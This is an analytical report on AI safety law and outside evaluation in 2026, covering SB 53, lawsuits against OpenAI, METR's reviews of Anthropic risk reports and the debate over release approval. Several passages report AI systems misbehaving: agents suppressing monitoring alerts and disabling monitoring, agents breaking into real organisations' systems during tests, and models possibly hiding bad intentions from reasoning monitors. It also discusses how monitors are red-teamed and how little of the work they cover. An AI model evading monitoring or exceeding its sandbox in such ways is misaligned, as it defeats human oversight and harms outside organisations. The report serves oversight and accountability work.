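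Another kind of reportable incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is closer to the definition than the break-in was. Whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much danger their behaviour revealed, and OpenAI would be the first to judge both.

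In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not support the original bill until after Newsom signed it. The proposal would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that damaged another company's systems without exposing confidential information.

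### How a voluntary framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security of the model weights and risks from internal use, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

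Once the company has published its promises, breaking them is a violation even if nobody is harmed. For example, if the company promises in its framework that outside experts will attack the safeguards before every major release, and then skips this step, the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous. Skipping the step is not a violation if the framework states only that the company "may consult" outside experts.

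The law can therefore discourage companies from making precise promises. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk is too vague to enforce easily. A cautious company lawyer might advise against publishing a specific pass mark, such as 200 hours of red-teaming, because it would be much easier to enforce.

A company can also change its promises, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore relax a requirement, release a model a week later and explain the change only after customers had the model. Once the explanation was published, outsiders could at least compare the dates of the change and the release.

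The document a company designates as its framework may affect which of its promises are binding under SB 53. Since May 2026, OpenAI has used its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its duties in California. A promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework might therefore not be binding under the Act, although a misleading public statement about that promise could still violate the Act.

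California does not tell OpenAI which safety promises to make, but OpenAI has to keep whatever promises it includes in the framework that it publishes under SB 53. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026), by the same reporter, called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment rather than a legal requirement. The July description is incomplete, because only the choice of promises is voluntary.

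### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about such a promise began about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

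The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework and therefore the law. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the misalignment safeguards that version 2 of the framework requires before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous. In the system card, it had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

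The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording, though OpenAI's interpretation makes some practical sense, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour is less likely to carry out a long attack by itself. But under OpenAI's framework, limited autonomy is one of the claims staff can make in a misalignment safeguards report, so it looks more like something to argue in the report than a reason not to write one.

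To win under SB 53, though, the attorney general would have to establish several further facts:

- The disputed requirement was part of the framework that OpenAI had published under the Act.
- The requirement applied to a model that OpenAI only treated as High as a precaution. OpenAI's statement that the launch activated "the associated safeguards" suggests that it did.
- OpenAI used the model on a large scale internally. The public release alone would not trigger this particular requirement.
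- The safeguards were missing or inadequate at that time. A system card that does not mention a safeguard is weak proof that the company had none.

The Act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the duty to follow the framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its own rule, it could escape liability for saying it had complied but still owe a penalty for failing to comply. A court might also ask whether the qualification in the system card materially changed the framework, because OpenAI would have had to publish and justify such a change.

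No outcome has been made public. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case over this model since.

The dispute resumed after the Hugging Face break-in. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model involved "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. His argument is much stronger for the models in that attack, which reportedly worked independently for days, than for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the attack does not show what the older model could do in February.

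Several experts also told Nolan that the models in the attack appeared to be Critical, which should have halted their development. Johnston agreed but thought the wording might leave room for dispute, because one way of qualifying as Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The flaws in the Hugging Face attack might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker full control of an operating system. A court would have difficulty settling arguments like this, so a company that wants its capability findings to withstand challenge should define such phrases before it tests a model.

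### The lawsuits of November 2026

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and filed the case on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

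The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 does not. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty for reporting failures but not a court order to change how a company tests its models. Bonta is asking for such an order. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The penalty for each defendant would be $200,000 if a court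 counted 80 incidents as violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, so the state could try to use a breach of SB 53 as part of its case, though it would still have to prove the breach.

The case has already shown how much a developer's public documents can leave out. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that readers of its system cards could not have known. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure counts incidents that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

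The subpoena has also not produced all the evidence the state wants. Bonta's office says OpenAI supplied mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

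Four days before California sued, four non-profits brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on that older law. The groups want a court order, not SB 53's penalty, which only the attorney general can recover.

The non-profits quote the companies' own warnings at length, including one from a filing that Anthropic made that week for its planned share sale. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Plaintiffs could quote a capability report in the same way. If staff write that a model can attack hardened systems by itself, plaintiffs may later use that sentence to help show that the company knew about the danger. Lawyers may therefore press staff to soften their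 language. But softening a finding until it misleads readers could break SB 53, and executives need the plain version to decide whether to release the model.

### New York, Illinois and California's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report any incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. Her office also announced a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and higher penalties than California's for repeat violations.

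The shorter deadline will probably change developers' work more than the penalties will. In 15 days, staff can often find out what went wrong and which claims in the safeguards report no longer hold, but after three days they may know only that something happened. Developers will need to agree in advance who decides that an event is an incident, and to write a first notice that separates confirmed facts from suspicions.

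Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. A draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the State Assembly, would have had outside auditors check every year from 2030 whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The 2030 start was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but lawmakers left the audits out of the final Act.

Staff should keep dated records of when they set an indicative threshold, which model version they tested and who approved an exception, because auditors will need them for the annual audit.

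California's SB 813 and AB 1405, from September 2026, concern the outsiders who check developers' work. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 to let the state recognise private bodies that would certify how developers manage risk. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 the same year to create a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Such measures could make a report's section on outside evaluators more informative, though they add little to its technical content. Readers could look up who the evaluators were and which rules they had to follow.

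The table compares the main documents under the California and New York laws and the audits in Illinois.

| Law | Document | Recipient | Timing | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | The public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | None required | $1 million per violation, including failure to follow the framework |
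| California SB 53 | Transparency report | The public | By deployment | None required; large developers disclose how far evaluators were involved | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | None required | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | The office reviews reports | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
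| New York RAISE Act | Incident report | The state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new state office oversees developers | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit | Set by the statute | Every year from 2028 | Independent auditor | Set by the statute |

### Federal agreements and requests

Developers deal with the federal government mostly through agreements. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls". Press reports said it also covered an external auditor and a board committee.

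The government cannot fine a company for breaking the accord. "Robust" is also about as hard to test as "sufficiently minimize". But California could enforce a promise from the accord, such as hiring an auditor every year, if a developer wrote it into the framework it publishes under SB 53.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to get access to major new models before and after release. These agreements give the government its own evidence, which a transparency report would not. A developer can use the results in both its capability report and its safeguards report, but it should state which version CAISI tested and whether the safeguards were on. The agreements do not give CAISI the power to approve or block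 a model's release.

The government also reportedly asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI had released the model by late July.

A request like this can work quickly, and it lets officials respond to secret evidence that they could not put in a public rule. But outsiders cannot tell which test result prompted it or what would have satisfied the officials, so other developers cannot use it to judge their own models. The company can also refuse. A developer that receives such a request should record it and the evidence both sides discussed with the release decision, so that later readers can tell whether the limits on access came from the safeguards report or from the government.

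Congress has not agreed on a law to replace these arrangements. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some legislators have proposed compulsory independent security audits for the most powerful models. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and expects an opportunity for one in early 2027.

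Federal action could also remove some of developers' current duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A national law with weaker reporting rules could therefore leave the public with less information than California requires today, depending on how far it overrode state law.

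## Checking the reports from outside the company

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code guarantees that outsiders will test a model, so a regulator may have only the developer's account of what the tests found. Outsiders can check that account by repeating the capability tests, attacking the safeguards, reviewing the argument with access to the full report, or auditing whether the company followed its own procedure. These checks catch different mistakes, so a reader who sees that outsiders "evaluated" a model should find out which checks they ran.

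| Check | Access needed | Time | Expertise | A false claim it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the capability tests | The model with refusals off, good tools and its raw reasoning | At least 20 business days for most risks, in the EU code's example | Elicitation, and the dangerous field itself | "The model can't do this", when staff tested it with poor tools |
| Attacking the safeguards | The complete system, at the settings people really use | Three weeks in METR's two recent exercises | Red-teaming | "Our monitors catch sabotage", when a simple trick gets past them |
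| Reviewing the argument | The unredacted report, the data behind it, and staff who answer questions | One to three months in METR's reviews | Test design, statistics and the threat model | "The risk is very low", when the evidence is a vague survey |
| Auditing the procedure | Logs, dated records and private interviews | Every year, or continuously | Auditing and software engineering | "Our filters protect this model", when they don't run for some users |

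### Repeating the capability tests

An outside tester who is given a weaker version of the model than the company's staff use may wrongly confirm that the model lacks an ability. METR has dealt with this by asking developers to confirm a list of assumptions. The list in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the assumptions that METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company, that METR can read the model's raw reasoning instead of a summary, and that nobody trained the model to silently lose a relevant ability. Anyone who commissions outside tests could reuse this list.

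The UK's AISI tests some models before release. It has no statutory powers, so it works by agreement with developers and cannot demand a model or block a launch. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can order a developer to give it access. AISI tested Astra before release, but its supply-chain results came out 25 days after the launch. Customers could not see them until then, although OpenAI may have seen them sooner.

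Outside tests also share the weaknesses of other tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. A second team can show that the first made a mistake, but if both teams get the same answer from similar tests, they may have made the same mistake.

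Outside testing can also cause damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during evaluations built by the same outside partner. The partner's evaluations told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. An agreement on outside testing should therefore settle who checks that the test environment is contained and who can stop a run.

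### Attacking the safeguards

In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring for misaligned models. They also found several new vulnerabilities.

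Those results are useful for so little effort, and they suggest that more people with more time would find more vulnerabilities. But a list of vulnerabilities does not show how often a monitor fails in ordinary use. To estimate that, outsiders also need to know how much of the work the monitor covers. In early 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. If a monitor checks a random 10% of the work and catches 90% of the sabotage in it, it catches only 9% of all sabotage. A red team that attacked only monitored sessions would report a catch rate of 90%.

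Outside testers who attack safeguards against misuse also need a subject expert to check the model's answers, because a jailbreak achieves little if the resulting answer about a pathogen sounds plausible but is wrong.

### Reviewing the argument

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for possible future duties under the company's policy. The report concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take harmful actions of their own accord.

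METR saw the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that the model had not reached a threshold for autonomy. It agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be able to pursue bad aims, or recognise a test, without writing anything suspicious in its reasoning.

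The review's most valuable result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and monitors that read its reasoning will then miss them.

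METR grades each main claim in a report on whether the reasoning supports it and whether the developer has given enough information, then states whether it agrees. The counts below add up the grades from the pilot review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (which covers Claude Opus 4.6), and the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

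| Anthropic's report | Claims graded | Claims with significant problems in the reasoning | Claims METR agreed or mostly agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | 16 | 3 | 16 |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Section on automated research, February 2026 Risk Report | 5 | 3 | 4 |

METR graded the two reports at different stages, so the higher share of problems in 2026 does not show that Anthropic's reasoning got worse. METR graded the pilot report after Anthropic had revised it, and the revision helped cut the number of significant issues from six to three. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR graded the first version and dropped two significant issues after Anthropic revised it.

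METR often agreed with a conclusion even though it found the argument weak, because it had other evidence. It said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. On automated research, METR would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. METR's agreement is good evidence that the risk was low, but it does not show that Anthropic had adequate grounds for its conclusions when it decided to release the model, since the evidence from public use did not yet exist.

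The weakest part of the argument was a survey. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the most reassuring answer available. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the company's next safety level applied.

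Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the follow-up, and that the company had counted the missing response as a negative one. The public system card mentioned the five employees, but METR learned about the missing answer only from private correspondence. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "below 1%".

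Zach Stein-Perlman, who founded AI Lab Watch, made a similar criticism of the industry in 2025, arguing that companies' published test results often did not support their conclusions. The problem continued after 2025, but a reviewer with access to the full report can now point to the faulty step, and Anthropic has revised several reports in response.

### When the reviewer and the company disagree

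METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

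For the section on automated research, METR investigated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work from 12 August to 29 October. METR staff were given interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

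Anthropic's threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of progress, so METR's estimate of about 1.9 is almost exactly at the threshold. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that it had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that nobody could say this with confidence after METR's report. Anthropic's finding is partly defensible because METR's estimate was for a more advanced internal model and the lower end of its range is well below two. But the upper end is well above two, and thezvi notes that the two models are reasonably close in ability. The evidence fits "cannot rule it out" better than "not crossed", and Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required it to treat a model as over the threshold if it could not rule that out.

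The case also shows how little power a reviewer has. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still made the finding.

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside review of Risk Reports in some circumstances. Anthropic says the reviewers must know AI safety research well, have an incentive to be candid about the company and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish a review of the company's reasoning, analysis and decisions. When the policy came out in February, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require outside review and that it was running pilots. Since version 3.2, released in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This is an improvement, because Anthropic could otherwise choose lenient reviewers.

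### Auditing the procedure

Anthropic launched its classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 with a long report on how well they worked. For the next eleven months, the classifiers did not run on about 133 million conversations with the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report. The 2025 test results could still all be accurate, and a red team attacking the public product would have found the classifiers working. An auditor could have caught the problem by listing every route to the model and checking the logs for which classifiers ran on each.

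Audits depend on complete records. Companies do not always know what records they have, and preparing for an audit can expose what they missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real systems during cyber tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no others of similar or greater severity. The wider search is reassuring, though it relies on the company's own model to recognise misconduct by related models.

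Auditors also need to talk to staff in private. For the 2025 pilot, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its checklist, to compare the two accounts. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other employees directly, but METR managed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence.

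Interviews will not work if employees are afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the company should tell staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator.

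Some problems will not appear in records. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he emphasized culture over specific rules. An auditor can confirm that a committee met and signed a form, but will find it much harder to tell whether anyone there felt able to object.

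### Late and missing reports

Outside reviews usually arrive too late to inform the release decision, though they can improve the next report. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report 30 days after Anthropic released the report. The review of the February Risk Report took 73 days, and the two reviews of the August report took 67 and 83. By the time the last one appeared, the evidence in the August report was 16 weeks old.

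Developers have also published their own documents late or not at all. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. A large developer that did the same with a covered model today would risk a penalty under SB 53.

A missing outside review is harder to notice than a missing system card. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR let companies withdraw at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, so a company that disliked the findings could have left without the public learning that it had taken part. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

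Anthropic accepted a better arrangement for METR's reviews of its reports in early 2026. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have known to ask why if no review had appeared.

### What to redact, and for whom

In its policy, Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Public safety covers information that would help someone make a weapon or get past the safeguards. These reasons apply with different force to different readers, so a developer need not withhold the same material from all of them. A sensible division might look like this:

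| Sensitive material | The public | An outside evaluator | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers about weapons | The subject, the score and what it means | Everything, if the evaluator has suitable expertise and security | Everything, through a secure channel |
| Working jailbreaks and weak points in monitors | The effort each took, and whether staff fixed it | Enough to repeat the attack | Full results, with examples on request |
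| Training methods and computing power | A rough comparison with earlier models | The figures that the safety argument depends on | Everything relevant, under confidentiality rules |

The public still has to trust that the redacted passages don't change the conclusion. METR addresses this by asking how much the developer redacted, whether its stated reasons are right, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affect any of METR's disagreements with the report.

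The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. In the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how far the model's training had scaled up, and Anthropic added a description to the public report.

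An attestation like this covers only what the developer marked as redacted. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published other facts it had shared privately. The reviewer's own text may also need the company's approval. Under METR's nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic had a chance to redact the Opus 4.6 review, and METR reworded one minor point about changes in training. Anthropic could still veto the October 2026 review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions.

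The method reached its limit in November, when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about the speed-up at the company. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance, and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. METR's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of its summary, explains that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. METR listed which key evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

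METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. That is enough when the redacted passages are marginal, but if they contain the main evidence, readers need a second evaluator or a regulator to examine the same files and say whether it agrees with METR.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same commitment. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An embedded team could carry out all four kinds of check and start before a release instead of months afterwards.

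Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They have a good point, because Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation contract if Faculty's findings damaged the relationship. It is hard to see how Faculty could meet the conflict-of-interest standard that Anthropic sets for reviewers of its Risk Reports.

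Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. At least one evaluator, METR, can probably afford this, since it announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

The companies and evaluators have also argued about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

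Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. Faculty is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and if Anthropic counts it as a new firm, Faculty may not be free to publish a critical report. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

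Both companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. The risk is real. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But some proposed remedies would weaken the checks. One would have company employees observe the embedded teams at work, which would prevent private interviews unless the observers left the room. Another would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because the field has so few qualified people, that would make it harder to compare companies' safeguards.

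In an October post quoted by CNBC, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. The two companies could answer many of the objections by publishing their contract terms on access, payment, redaction and vetoes, including whether an evaluator may announce that it has quit.

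## Whether release should legally depend on the reports

METR could publish its disagreement with Anthropic about automated research, but it could not block a model's release. A law could give a regulator that power by making release depend on the capability report and the safeguards report. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for federal rules in 2026, but neither asked for officials to approve each model before release.

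### Four designs

The mildest design requires developers to publish their findings and penalizes false statements. California's SB 53 is close to this. The reports have to be accurate, but they don't have to show that the model is safe, so a developer could publish an honest account of weak safeguards and release the model the same day.

Under a notification rule such as the EU's, the developer also gives a regulator its confidential evidence and its reasons for finding the risk acceptable, but can launch without waiting for a reply.

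A waiting period goes further by requiring the developer to file the reports and then hold the model back from release for a fixed time while officials decide whether to object. American merger law works roughly like this. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

Under an approval rule, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator agrees that the evidence is good enough.

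| Design | What the reports must show | Who has to prove what | If the regulator lacks staff or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, with liability for false statements | An accurate account of the tests, safeguards and remaining risk | The government must prove that a statement was false or misleading | False statements go unpunished unless an employee or outsider exposes them |
| Notify the regulator | A reasoned case that the developer's own finding is sound | The government must prove a breach before it acts | Reports sit unread while customers use the model |
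| Notify and wait | A case strong enough to survive officials' questions | The government must justify an objection before the deadline | The deadline passes and the developer releases the model |
| Approval | That the safeguards keep the risk below the legal standard | The developer must convince the regulator | Safe and dangerous models wait in the same queue |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose staff cannot rule out that a model helps novices make a weapon, and red-teamers have beaten its safeguards once in 3,000 hours. Officials might be unable to prove that the model is dangerous, and the developer unable to prove that it is safe. The developer could not release the model under an approval rule, but could under the other three. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors the adage "assume it's unsafe until proven safe" for judging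 safety cases.

Staffing can matter as much as the legal standard. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the EU relies on a team of 36 for enforcement. If half of them reviewed reports for 46 weeks a year, and each review took three people ten weeks, they could finish about 27 a year. If developers filed 40 reports a year, 13 would go unread. Under a waiting period, those 13 models would be released and would appear to have passed review. Under an approval rule, the backlog would reach 39 models after three years, and officials would face heavy pressure to approve models quickly.

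### Who supports what

The argument for requiring approval before release predates the reports. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that governments might need to license the most dangerous models where milder rules looked inadequate. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues explained how a developer could use a safety case to show a regulator that a model was safe enough, and what still had to happen before regulators could rely heavily on such cases.

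Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a version of this in 2025. Their bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to comply with the testing programme to deploy a model, which is a slightly weaker condition than convincing officials that the risk is acceptable.

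In May 2026, the Trump administration was also reportedly considering whether to require government clearance before some releases, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about cyberattacks. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* notes that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs.

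In September, President Trump wrote that strong rules would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The accord he signed with six companies later that month is voluntary.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) called for binding rules but did not propose that a regulator decide on each release. He wanted common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, all mandatory and tied to what a model can do. He also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had asked for mandatory evaluation gates before deployment, but Lehane described the gate as a step OpenAI already takes before wider use inside the company.

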